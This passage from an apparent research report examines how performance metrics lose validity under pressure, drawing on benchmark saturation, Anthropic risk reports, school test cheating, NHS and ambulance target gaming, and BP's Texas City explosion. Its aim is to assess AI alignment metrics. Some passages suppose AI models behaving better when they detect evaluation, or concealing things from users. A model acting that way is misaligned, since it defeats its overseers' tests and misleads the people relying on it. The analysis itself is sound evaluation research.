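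Most reactors are in that first column. The antinuclear group Beyond Nuclear (2024) published each reactor's average column from late 2000 to late 2023, and the overall average was 1.22. Since every other column counts as at least 2, reactors must have spent at least 78% of their quarters in the first column. LaSalle Unit 1 and Vogtle Unit 3 shared the best average, but Vogtle Unit 3 had only a few months of records because it entered commercial operation in July 2023. A scale like this can still serve its main purpose of directing inspectors to the few plants in trouble, but it is of very little use for comparing the rest.

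It also has to identify the right plants, and in 2002 it missed one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* says the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had only green ratings, the best color, for the first quarter of that year. The plant shut down that quarter and stayed shut for more than two years. Corrosion had eaten a cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC later calculated that the plant's problems had brought it closer to a meltdown than any US reactor since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The owner admitted that it had put production ahead of safety.

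A corroding reactor lid causes no scrams (emergency shutdowns) until it fails, so an accurate count of scrams could still have given no warning. An AI company that relies on counts of visible incidents runs the same risk with a fault that builds up slowly. The case shows that a plant could have a top rating and still be in serious danger, but one plant is not enough to estimate how often the ratings miss such faults.

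The industry argues that the high scores reflect real improvement. NEI Nuclear Notes (2015), the blog of the industry's trade association, reported that safety systems were available at least 93% of the time in every year since 1999, and 96% in 2014. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* reports that every indicator kept by the NRC and by the industry's own oversight body improved over 20 years, and that risk fell by a factor of three to seven at a range of representative plants.

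The risk figures concern accidents rather than indicators, but they come from NRC models in which risk fell because equipment became more reliable and fewer events tested the plants. If a plant had reduced its scrams by hesitating to shut down when it should have, the modeled risk could have fallen as well. The figures are therefore evidence of real improvement, but not a fully independent check on the scores. Plants could have become much safer on average while the indicators missed certain faults, and the spread of the scores would be narrow whether or not the indicators missed them.

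### Sixty AI benchmarks

Scores on language model benchmarks can bunch together within two years. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks between 1 and 114 months old and recorded 14 properties of each, such as age, size and language. They call a benchmark saturated if it no longer ranks the top models and those models are close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the models are still far below that score, they call the benchmark stagnated. Faulty questions can also hold scores down. OpenAI found that in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, many of the problems that models often failed had tests that reject correct solutions.

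Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap. This gives a ratio *R*, and the saturation index is exp(−*R*²). The index equals 1 when the two scores are the same and approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation and one of at least 0.9 as very high. They calculate the standard error as though a test of *n* questions had only √*n*, to keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results.

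This adjustment can greatly change the index. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 89%. With 100 effective questions, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, *R* is 0.23 and the index is 0.95, which is classed as very high saturation. If all 10,000 questions count, the standard error is 0.43 points, *R* is 2.3 and the index is 0.005, which falls in the lowest of the five categories.

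Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 with very high saturation. When they counted every question in full, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though most moved only to a neighboring one and the ranking changed little. The claim that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated is therefore much less certain than the claim that some are more saturated than others. The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling and the index cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation.

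Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often, but the trend was not statistically significant. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old. Age and test size did stand out when Akhtar and colleagues analyzed the properties jointly. The effect of size follows partly from their formula, since a larger test has a smaller error and so a lower index for the same gap.

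The study also compares old and new benchmarks at one point in time, whereas Meyer followed the same measures for years. This comparison probably understates the effect of age, because benchmarks that developers dropped after saturation are likely to be missing. Benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five of them, and all benchmarks needed reasonably current results.

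| Property | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | Multilingual ones less saturated, but 16 months younger on average |
| Answer format | 28 closed-ended, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Question templates | 14 with, 46 without | No significant difference |
| Known quality problems | 40 with, 20 without | Flawed ones more saturated, but about 21 months older on average |
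| Source of questions | Experts, crowdworkers or synthetic generation | Expert-curated ones less saturated at similar ages |

Four benchmarks are too few for the result on private test data to count much against held-out evaluations. Even if hiding the data halved the saturation rate, from 48% to 24%, the chance that at least two of the four would be saturated would still be about one in four. Hiding the data keeps models from memorizing the answers, but it cannot keep them from saturating a test by getting better at the task. If every model scores 98% on a private test, the test can no longer be used to rank them, but the score is more believable than a 98% on a public test.

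Expert curation looks more promising. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, two sets of difficult reasoning problems, were still unsaturated in the study despite long exposure. This may be because experts write harder questions, in which case curation only delays saturation until models catch up. The study cannot determine whether this is so, and it covers benchmarks that companies mostly use to measure capability. Alignment tests may saturate sooner, because a developer can train a model to refuse a known set of malicious requests far more easily than to solve a new kind of reasoning problem.

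### Saturated tests at Anthropic

Some tests that bear directly on Anthropic's risk thresholds have saturated. One threshold concerns automated AI research, which Anthropic regards as a potential danger once AI has doubled the pace of progress from its level before AI contributed, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). These tests measure capability, but their results appear in the same risk reports as the alignment metrics.

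Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had saturated by the time of its February 2026 risk report. The company therefore based its conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random and had all given the same answer, as many as 17% of the staff could plausibly have disagreed. METR (2026) would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, and recommended a larger survey with finer answer options and indicators that give earlier warning.

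In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat the best human results on every task in Anthropic's automated research suite. The suite had stopped being useful because passing the human level no longer answered whether a model could replace a researcher. The notes on the model's system card in *Section 2* call the suite saturated, but in a different sense from Akhtar and colleagues, since the models' scores still differed widely. On a task that involved making a piece of code run faster, Mythos Preview's best speedup was 399-fold, compared with 190-fold for Opus 4.6 and 252-fold for the older Opus 4.5.

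By August, Anthropic was less confident that it was still below the threshold. Its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to its report, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A company most needs a test to work as its models approach a threshold, but these tests stopped measuring improvement before the models reached it.

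Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also updated two thresholds, one for automated research and one for new chemical and biological weapons. The weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build such weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might significantly help people trying to build these weapons but did not meet the new threshold.

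The new wording may well describe the danger better, but it makes the latest result hard to compare with earlier ones, since a model that stays below the new threshold might have crossed the old one. Meyer makes a similar point about the thermometer-shaped signs charities use to show how much they have raised. Organizers can judge whether a campaign is on track because they remember how far the last one had got by the same date, but the comparison becomes unreliable if they suddenly double the goal.

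In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the filing, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

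Within a year, Anthropic had gone from task scores to a staff survey and then to a forecast. Meyer and Gupta described firms making similar changes over decades as each measure stopped being useful. A forecast can give earlier warning than a test of existing models, but it depends more on the company's judgment and is harder for outsiders to check.

### A constant rate and growing harm

Scores can also converge because the scale has a limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any score that has an upper limit and never falls as developers use more computing power. The gap between a model whose computing power grows quickly and one whose computing power grows more slowly must eventually shrink to zero, because both scores approach the same limit. The proof covers misbehavior rates only if more computing power never makes behavior worse, which is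 not guaranteed. But any percentage leaves little room to show differences near 0% or 100%.

The differences may still matter a lot, because each instance of misbehavior can do more harm as models become more capable and people entrust them with more. Fogelson and colleagues write expected harm as *H* = ε*r*ᵗ, where ε is the rate of misbehavior, *r* is the factor by which the harm per instance grows each year, and *t* is the number of years. If ε stays constant and *r* is 2, expected harm doubles every year while the dashboard shows no change.

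Expected harm can rise even when the rate of misbehavior falls. Suppose two companies halve their models' rates every year, but the harm per incident triples. In the table, the harm from one incident in the first year is set at 1.

| Year | Rate, company A | Rate, company B | Harm per incident | Harm per 1,000 sessions, A | Harm per 1,000 sessions, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 1 | 8 | 4 |
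| 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 27 | 27 | 13.5 |

After three years, both companies' rates have fallen to an eighth of their original level, and the gap between them has shrunk from 0.4 percentage points to 0.05, too small to see on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%. Yet expected harm per session has more than tripled at both companies, and so has the difference between them. Each company would have had to cut its rate by two-thirds every year to keep expected harm per session constant. If the number of sessions also doubled every year, total expected harm would be 27 times its original level after three years.

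The tripling is an invented figure. Fogelson and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration and do not estimate *r*, which could be well below 3 if companies limit what their models can access or catch mistakes before they cause damage. It could also differ greatly between kinds of misbehavior, since a misleading summary may do no more damage than it did a year ago while an unauthorized change to a company's servers does far more. Because a misbehavior rate does not measure damage, a company would also have to record how much damage each incident did, or could have done, and judge severity by the same standard every year.

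## Field studies of targets in public services

Meyer's long records show scores bunching together, but they rarely include a second measurement of the same performance. The evidence from schools, hospitals and employment services is stronger, because researchers could sometimes compare an official score with a figure that the people under pressure did not help produce.

### School tests

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district bought ordinary multiple-choice tests from commercial publishers, made each school's results public, and switched to a different test in 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third graders in 36 schools. The scores below are grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the average for a child in the seventh month of third grade and a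 school year counts as ten months.

| Year | Test | Who gave it | Median school's math score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Old | District | 4.25 |
| 1987 | New | District | 3.7 |
| 1990 | New | District | 4.3 |
| 1990 | Old | Researchers | 3.83 |

Scores fell by about half a school year when the district changed tests, and then climbed back. Official math scores were about the same in 1986 and 1990, but on the old test the median school had lost about four months. Even that comparison overstates the 1990 result, because the publisher had set the old test's norms (the national results that define an average score) seven years before those of the new test, and they were easier to meet. On newer norms, the 1990 result on the old test drops from 3.83 to 3.7, which is six months below the official score.

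The median school had also scored 3.7 in 1987, when the new test was still unfamiliar. So the score on a test that teachers had not been preparing students for was the same in both years, while the official score rose by six months. The exact match may be luck, since the two figures come from different tests, but it suggests that students had learned little extra mathematics.

Koretz and colleagues checked whether students had tried less hard because the test did not count. A few weeks after the official test, they gave about 135 students a parallel form of it, with different questions of the same kind. Scores were within a month of the official ones, so low effort cannot explain the gap. They also wrote a test that covered the same content but included open-ended questions, and used results from two other districts to correct for its greater difficulty. Students scored seven months lower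 on this test than on the official one in math, and three months lower in reading.

Reading scores followed a different path. They fell by eight months when the test changed, and three years later the median school had regained only one month. In 1990 the median school did about equally well on the old and new tests. High stakes evidently inflate some scores more than others, even in the same schools.

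These were preliminary results for one grade in one district. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects that the study identifies neither the district nor the tests. Koretz and colleagues had to promise confidentiality to get access. Many districts had refused to take part because of the work involved and the political risk, and one withdrew a few weeks before the testing. If the districts with the most inflated scores were the most likely to refuse, studies like this one understate score inflation.

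Some teachers in Chicago went beyond teaching to the test and cheated by changing their students' answers. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) looked for these teachers in the city's test records from 1993 to 2000, which contained every answer from students in grades three to seven. They expected a classroom where the teacher cheated to have an unusually large gain in scores one year, followed by a small gain or a loss the next. They also expected odd patterns of answers, such as many students giving identical blocks of answers, or students missing easy questions but getting hard ones right.

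Either sign can occur by chance, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how many honest classrooms would show both and counted the excess. If each sign appears in 5% of classrooms and the two are unrelated among honest ones, about 0.25% should show both. On any one subject test, about 1.1% actually did. Across all four tests, they estimated cheating in 4–5% of classrooms a year, or about 200.

They then altered real answer sheets to test their method. When they corrected six answers for half of the students in a class, it detected just over half of the crude cases and about a third of the careful ones, so the true rate of cheating may well have been higher than their estimate. The method would also have wrongly flagged, almost 40% of the time, an honest teacher whose instruction raised every student's score by nine correct answers, though gains that large occurred in only about one classroom in 1,000.

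*Catching Cheating Teachers* describes a 2002 retest in Chicago, for which the head of the city's schools invited the two economists to choose classrooms. Three to four weeks after the original test, trained staff from the district's central office gave a different version of it to 117 classrooms and closely guarded the answer sheets. The 51 classrooms with both large gains and suspicious answers lost 16.2 points in reading, more than the 15 or so points a typical student gains in a year. Another 21, with suspicious answers but no large gain, lost 8.8 points in reading. Classrooms with large gains and ordinary answers improved slightly, while randomly chosen ones lost 2.3 points in reading and math combined. Math showed a similar but weaker pattern.

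Staff told the students that the retest would not affect them, but any loss of effort should have lowered the scores of every group. The retest could therefore distinguish real learning from false scores in classrooms with equally impressive original results. Because Jacob and Levitt mostly chose extreme cases for the retest, the results are not evidence of how common cheating was.

Cheating also had little effect on the city's average. Jacob and Levitt calculated that even if every teacher who started cheating because of new policies had raised scores by two grades, the average reading score would have risen by only about a hundredth of a grade. Scores can thus be fairly accurate for a whole city but badly wrong for particular classrooms, and the city rewarded individual schools or put them on probation.

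### Waiting times in England

An organization can also meet a target without falsifying its records, by moving the delay to a stage that nobody measures. Van Thiel and Leeuw retell a case that the economist Peter Smith described in 1995. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had promised that no patient would spend more than two years on a waiting list for an operation, and average waits fell. But the clock started only after the first hospital consultation, and hospitals were postponing consultations. Suppose a patient used to wait three months to see a specialist and 24 more for the operation. If the hospital delays the consultation by six months and then operates after 18, it records a much shorter wait, though the patient still waits 27 months in all. The case does not show how many hospitals did this.

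Smith listed eight unintended consequences of monitoring performance:

- Tunnel vision is neglect of whatever nobody counts.
- Suboptimization is the pursuit of a unit's own goals at the expense of the whole organization.
- Myopia is a preference for short-term results.
- Measure fixation is attention to the number instead of its purpose.
- Misrepresentation is false or selective reporting.
- Misinterpretation is drawing the wrong conclusion from the figures.
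- Gaming is changing one's behavior to get a better assessment.
- Ossification is a paralysis that discourages new methods.

In a 1997 survey by Fitz-Gibbon, the head teachers of 104 British primary schools mentioned all of these problems except ossification in their answers to open-ended questions. Their answers show that people working under targets were familiar with the problems, but an opinion survey cannot measure the damage.

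The English NHS put much more pressure on its managers after 2000. From 2001 the government gave hospitals, and later other services, zero to three stars each year, based mostly on a few key targets. It published the ratings, and six of the 12 chief executives whose hospitals got no stars in the first year lost their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared the reported improvements with whatever outside evidence the two researchers could find.

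One target was that patients should spend no more than four hours in an emergency department. The share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. For the 2002–03 financial year, official figures showed that 139 of 158 hospital trusts (the organizations that run NHS hospitals) got at least 90% of patients through within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a national survey said they had stayed no longer than that. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%.

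The official numbers evidently overstated how well hospitals were doing, but patients' own reports also improved by eight percentage points, so at least part of the improvement was probably real. Patients don't remember waiting times exactly, and they and the hospitals may have started counting at different moments. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which also kept those ambulances from answering other calls.

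Government auditors checked waiting-list data by visiting 41 trusts without warning in 2002. They found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 trusts and deliberate misreporting at three. An earlier inquiry found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Neither inquiry covered the whole system, and Bevan and Hood point out that nobody audited the data systematically. They suggest that a government pleased with its results may not have wanted to look for errors.

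The worst harm they report occurred at a large hospital that met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and that is probably an undercount. Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted this shift of effort toward measured work. The hospital's waiting-time figures were accurate, so an audit of them would not have revealed the problem.

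### Ambulances and the eight-minute line

Ambulance services provide the best English evidence, because all four countries of the United Kingdom had the same target but only England tied it to published ratings. Services had to reach 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening ("category A") within eight minutes. In *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, Bevan and Hamblin (2009) report that three of England's 32 ambulance services met the target in the year to March 2001, before the ratings covered them. Four years later, 26 of 31 did. The Welsh service never reached 75%, and it also missed the lower targets of 65% and then 60% that its government set. Scotland also remained below 60%.

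England's health inspectorate then examined how the response times were distributed. Normally the number of calls declines gradually as response times get longer, but some services had a spike just below eight minutes and a shortage just above. For these services, the inspectors fitted a trend to the calls answered between seven and eight minutes, extended it by a minute, and compared the predicted number of calls with the recorded number. They concluded that staff had "corrected" times in about a third of services. Another service had spikes at every full minute, but only because it rounded its times.

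The inspectors estimated that the most extreme corrections could have improved a service's performance by 6% at most, while performance had improved by up to 20%. Bevan and Hamblin infer that the ratings produced large real gains. The inference is reasonable, but the 6% estimate covers only altered times. Services also decided which calls belonged in category A, and the share they put there ranged from less than 10% to more than 50%.

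Suppose a service reaches 280 of 400 category A calls in time, or 70%. If it moves 40 of the late calls to a less urgent category, its score rises to 280 out of 360, or 78%, and it meets the target without any ambulance arriving sooner. Staff at many services alleged that this kind of reclassification was happening. The inspectors found hard evidence of it only once, but a government audit in 2006 found that six of the 31 services had failed to record response times accurately, and that some had changed a call's category after the job was over.

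Services could also meet the target without misreporting times, but with serious drawbacks. Some reportedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls in eight minutes. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* describes a later practice of sending several vehicles to the same call so that one would arrive in time. As a result, services called off one in four vehicles before it arrived. The response times recorded in such cases may be accurate, but they are a poor guide to how well a service uses its ambulances.

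### Evidence that targets worked

The English cases come largely from inspections, leaks and complaints, which tend to uncover abuses. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman instead used data from all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006 to test whether the four-hour target had led hospitals to neglect other work or to make their waiting times look better than they were. They found dramatic improvements in waiting times and no evidence of any of the harmful side effects that others had suggested.

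This result is hard to reconcile with the stories of patients kept in ambulances, unless such practices were too rare or too local to affect the figures for 155 trusts. That is quite possible, since Bevan and Hood could not say how common they were. Kelman and Friedman would also have missed any effects that did not show up in their data. Their result is strong evidence against the idea that the target was mostly a sham, but it does not explain why official performance in 2004–05 was still 19 points higher than patients reported.

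Waiting lists for planned treatment also got shorter by more than gaming can easily explain. In March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months for admission, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compares England with Scotland before and after England adopted its targets. For example, if the share of long waits fell by ten percentage points in England and two in Scotland, the estimated effect of the targets would be eight points, assuming the share would have changed by the same amount in both countries without them.

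They found that the targets reduced the share of people waiting more than six, nine and 12 months relative to Scotland. The results varied depending on whether they used published or unpublished data, but the direction was the same with both. One likely reason for the variation is that Scotland's published statistics left out large numbers of waiting patients, as Bevan and Hamblin mention. An indicator can therefore be misleading even in a country with little pressure to improve it, which makes that country difficult to use as a comparison.

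The government also kept tightening the English limit on waiting times, from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. If the limit had stayed at 18 months, nearly all hospitals would soon have met it, and it would no longer have distinguished one from another.

Other things changed along with the targets. Nuffield Trust's *Fact or Fiction?* attributes part of the success to large increases in funding and to programs that spread good methods between hospitals. Bevan and Hamblin cite research that found total funding did not explain the differences between the UK countries. But England combined money, help and threats, so it is hard to say what the threats alone achieved.

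A more recent study by van Veen-Dirks, ter Bogt and van der Kolk also found benefits. It covered 105 municipal departments in the Netherlands, whose staff had duties such as issuing passports, updating the population register and dealing with residents in person. The University of Groningen's summary, *Results control in the public sector raises motivation and performance*, reports that departments performed better when managers set and monitored the results they wanted. This control strengthened extrinsic motivation, which comes from rewards and recognition, without weakening staff's interest in the work itself.

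The research drew on staff in those departments, so it lacks an outside check like the Chicago retest. Still, the result is plausible for this kind of work, because a resident who does not get a passport will notice and complain, so it is hard for a department to look good while performing badly. An AI company's customers will often notice when a model fails at a task, but they may not notice when it conceals something from them.

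### Job placement and crime

Employment programs can raise their scores by skipping difficult clients. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe a 1999 study of US job-training agencies in which Heinrich found that local administrators built a margin into their performance standards to reduce the risk of falling short. But the margin also makes clients who are hard to place even less attractive.

Agencies can also choose when to report. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) examines how US training agencies did this. Suppose an agency must place 60% of its trainees and has found jobs for 55 out of 100. If it keeps ten of the trainees without jobs enrolled until next year, it can report 55 out of 90, or 61%. Each trainee's job status is recorded accurately, and the average over several years hardly changes, but this year's figure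 overstates the agency's performance and the agency has spent time on paperwork that helps no one. AI companies have a similar choice when they decide when in training to run a test and which of several runs to report.

The best data on how providers choose clients come from the Netherlands. *Cream-skimming, parking and other intended and unintended effects* follows groups of unemployed and disabled people whom the state assigned to private providers between 2002 and 2005. Over this period, contracts gradually moved from paying partly for results to paying only for results, so the study could compare changes in groups under the new contracts with changes in groups under the old ones. It found that providers engaged in cream-skimming (favoring clients who were easier to place) and other gaming.

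However, these practices had little effect on the program's results. Full payment by results seems to have led to more job placements among the more employable clients, but not to longer-lasting jobs. The extra placements may have been worthwhile, but counting placements alone would have made the new contracts look better than they were. The study's main weakness is that the contracts did not change at random, so the comparison is valid only if the groups were otherwise alike.

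Surgeons face the same temptation when hospitals publish death rates. If about 2% of patients die, a surgeon who operates on 100 people a year expects two deaths, and one more raises the rate by half. Bevan and Hood cite anecdotal evidence that publication made surgeons reluctant to take high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain from an operation. Adjusting the rates for patients' risk can reduce this problem, but not when the numbers are so small.

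All of these distortions make performance look better than it is, but the Dutch police's performance looked worse than it was. The share of crimes they solved was falling, although they were arresting more offenders and the courts were prosecuting and punishing more of them. Wiebrens and Essers (1999), as reported by van Thiel and Leeuw, traced this to changes in crime. More offenders were acting in groups, for example in cases of vandalism, so each arrest cleared up fewer crimes on average. Crime had also become more violent, but the indicator counted serious and minor crimes equally.

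Suppose the police solve 300 of 1,000 crimes one year and arrest one person for each. Later they solve 250 of 1,000 and arrest two people for each. The share solved has dropped from 30% to 25%, while arrests have risen from 300 to 500. Wiebrens and Essers concluded that the share of crimes solved was a flawed indicator and that the police should replace it. Their evidence is weaker than a retest, because more arrests do not necessarily mean better policing and the arrest figures also come from the justice system.

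In this case the work had changed while the measure stayed the same, which none of Meyer and Gupta's four processes quite describes. Nobody had learned to exploit the measure, and the differences in performance had not shrunk. Alignment metrics could also understate improvement in this way. If people give each year's model harder and longer tasks, the rate of flagged behavior may rise even though each model behaves better than its predecessor on any given task.

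### What predicts decay

Four conditions of measurement help explain why some of these measures held up better than others. The evidence is limited, because no study has varied the conditions one at a time and researchers tend to study targets that have already aroused suspicion.

Higher stakes can lead to more cheating. In 1996 Chicago began to put schools with low reading scores on probation, and soon afterward it stopped promoting children in certain grades who failed the test. Jacob and Levitt found that in classrooms one standard deviation below average, the rate of cheating on a given test rose by 0.43 percentage points in response to probation and by about 0.65 in response to the promotion rule. These are large increases, since the overall rate was only 1.1%. Cheating did not change significantly in classrooms one standard deviation above average, where neither policy posed much of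 a threat.

Bevan and Hamblin conclude that a measure nobody has any reason to game will probably not change much. Scotland published hospital death and readmission rates for years in a form meant to spare hospitals' reputations, and hospital staff rarely used them. In an experiment with 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, those whose poor results appeared in a public report made more effort to improve than those that received the results privately or not at all.

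The way managers use a measure may matter as much as the stakes attached to it. Moynihan, Bækgaard and Jakobsen (2020), in *Tackling the Performance Regime Paradox*, found that professionals in Danish hospitals were more engaged in learning from performance goals if their managers used the data to solve problems, and less engaged if managers used them for reward and control. The study did not examine whether the data were accurate, but staff who expect help with a bad result have less reason to hide it.

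The second condition is control over the records. Third grade was the only grade in Chicago in which teachers could test their own students, and it had the highest rate of cheating. Teachers who tested their own students were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less likely in mixed-grade classrooms, where a cheater had to handle two answer keys. In the ambulance services, the staff under pressure could type in new times themselves. AI companies' test results come from software logs, which are harder to alter by hand than an answer sheet. But company staff still decide which sessions count and what the judge model should treat as misbehavior, so the sorting of emergency calls is a more relevant comparison.

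A predictable measurement is also easier to prepare for. British doctors reported that some hospitals brought in extra staff and canceled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. The figures for that period may have been correct but unrepresentative of an ordinary week. A model that can tell when it is being evaluated could likewise behave better during tests than in ordinary use, without any help from its developer.

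Changing the questions may not be enough to make a test unpredictable. The parallel form that Koretz and colleagues used had new questions, yet students did as well on it as on the official test. They did worse only when they took a test from another publisher or one with different kinds of questions. Similarly, in Chicago, reusing an old version of the test had no significant effect on cheating. If an AI company writes new scenarios from its old templates, a model may do well on them for the same reason it did well on the originals, and its score will be weak evidence of how it behaves in less familiar situations.

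LSE's *Improving public services*, which summarizes Bevan's research, argues that targets with sanctions can work if they capture an important part of performance directly and are hard to manipulate, but that gaming may undermine targets that rely on a proxy, as in policing. It counts ambulance response times among the good examples, even though Bevan's work describes staff altering them. Response times measure something that matters to patients, and they improved despite the manipulation. Most alignment metrics are closer to proxies, since companies use a model's behavior in a test to infer what it will do elsewhere.

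The fourth condition is whether a second measure exists and whether anyone acts on it. Patient surveys, the schools' old test and the timing of ambulance calls all revealed errors in scores that looked good. The most useful checks came from people who gained nothing from a good result. Discovery did not always end the abuse. Inspectors had identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders for altering response times. Up to three years later, after at least two changes of leadership, its control-room staff were still altering them. They changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

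## Case reports from firms

Investigators of corporate disasters can read the emails and presentations in which managers discussed their scores, so their reports are good evidence of how people come to trust a number that does not reflect the condition they care about. Inspectors of ambulance services could usually establish only that a score was wrong.

### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a stack, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) examines the causes. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chair, James Baker, studied how BP managed safety at all five of its US refineries.

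Both reports separate personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing falls, car crashes and other accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and other conditions that can lead to fires and explosions. BP relied mainly on injury rates to judge both. Its annual safety report on refining for 2005 tracked eight metrics, four on injuries or driving and four on the environment.

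An injury rate contains almost no information about explosions because they are so rare. Suppose a refinery with 2,000 workers has 20 injuries a year, and stricter rules on ladders and driving prevent ten of them. The injury rate halves, but the chance of an explosion stays the same.

In July 2004 the refinery's managers told BP's head of refining and marketing that their injury rate was the "best ever". Other figures from the site looked much worse. Leaks and other releases of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. The refinery completed 95% of its process safety tasks in 2002 but only 79% in 2004, against a target of 90%. In 2004 it ranked 79th out of 82 US refineries for the share of time its equipment was available for use. Three people died in accidents there that year.

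Some of the increase in leaks may reflect better counting, since the Baker panel says BP stepped up its monitoring and reporting of leaks between 2001 and 2003. The refinery's process safety manager blamed the fall in completed tasks on BP's removal of that measure from its bonus formula in 2003. Staff may have stopped doing the work, or they may earlier have marked tasks complete without doing them properly. Consultants who surveyed the refinery in late 2004 did find a habit of ticking boxes. The evidence from the equipment problems and the deaths doesn't depend on how these two measures are interpreted, and it also pointed to safety problems.

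The consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. They found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents", and workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about disasters. The refinery's safety plan of March 15, 2005 included a warning that someone would probably die at the site within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, and six days before the explosion, the refinery's top manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

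According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP's executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but decided not to because injury rates had improved. After three serious incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, a government report had already criticized the company for drawing conclusions about major hazards from its rate of lost-time injuries.

The recorded injury rate may also have understated actual injuries. The refinery's 2005 safety plan listed as a key risk that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences", and injured workers told the consultants that they felt blamed. The Baker panel concluded that BP's system probably led to underreporting of incidents and near misses. The equipment that released the liquid in 2005 had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Three were missing from every BP database, and BP had investigated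 only two of the eight as safety incidents. When a company rewards a low injury count, workers can lower it by being careful or by not reporting injuries. Comparing injury records with clinic visits or insurance claims would help show which is happening, since an injured worker may need treatment even if no one files a report.

Several of Meyer and Gupta's processes occurred here. Personal safety probably improved, which is positive learning, but the injury rate had never been a valid measure of explosion risk. Managers put their effort into what counted toward their results, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict. The consultants noted that injuries counted for or against the current managers, while the consequences of neglected equipment might fall on their successors. Suppression kept the differences between refineries from reaching the top of the company. BP combined its refineries' figures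 as they moved up, and the safety reports for its board left out Texas City's three major accidents of 2004.

The best early evidence was in the refinery's computer records, which managers did not review. During more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the level gauge. Government inspections were no substitute, because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) relied on the same flawed measure, concentrating on sites with high injury rates. It had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

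### Wells Fargo

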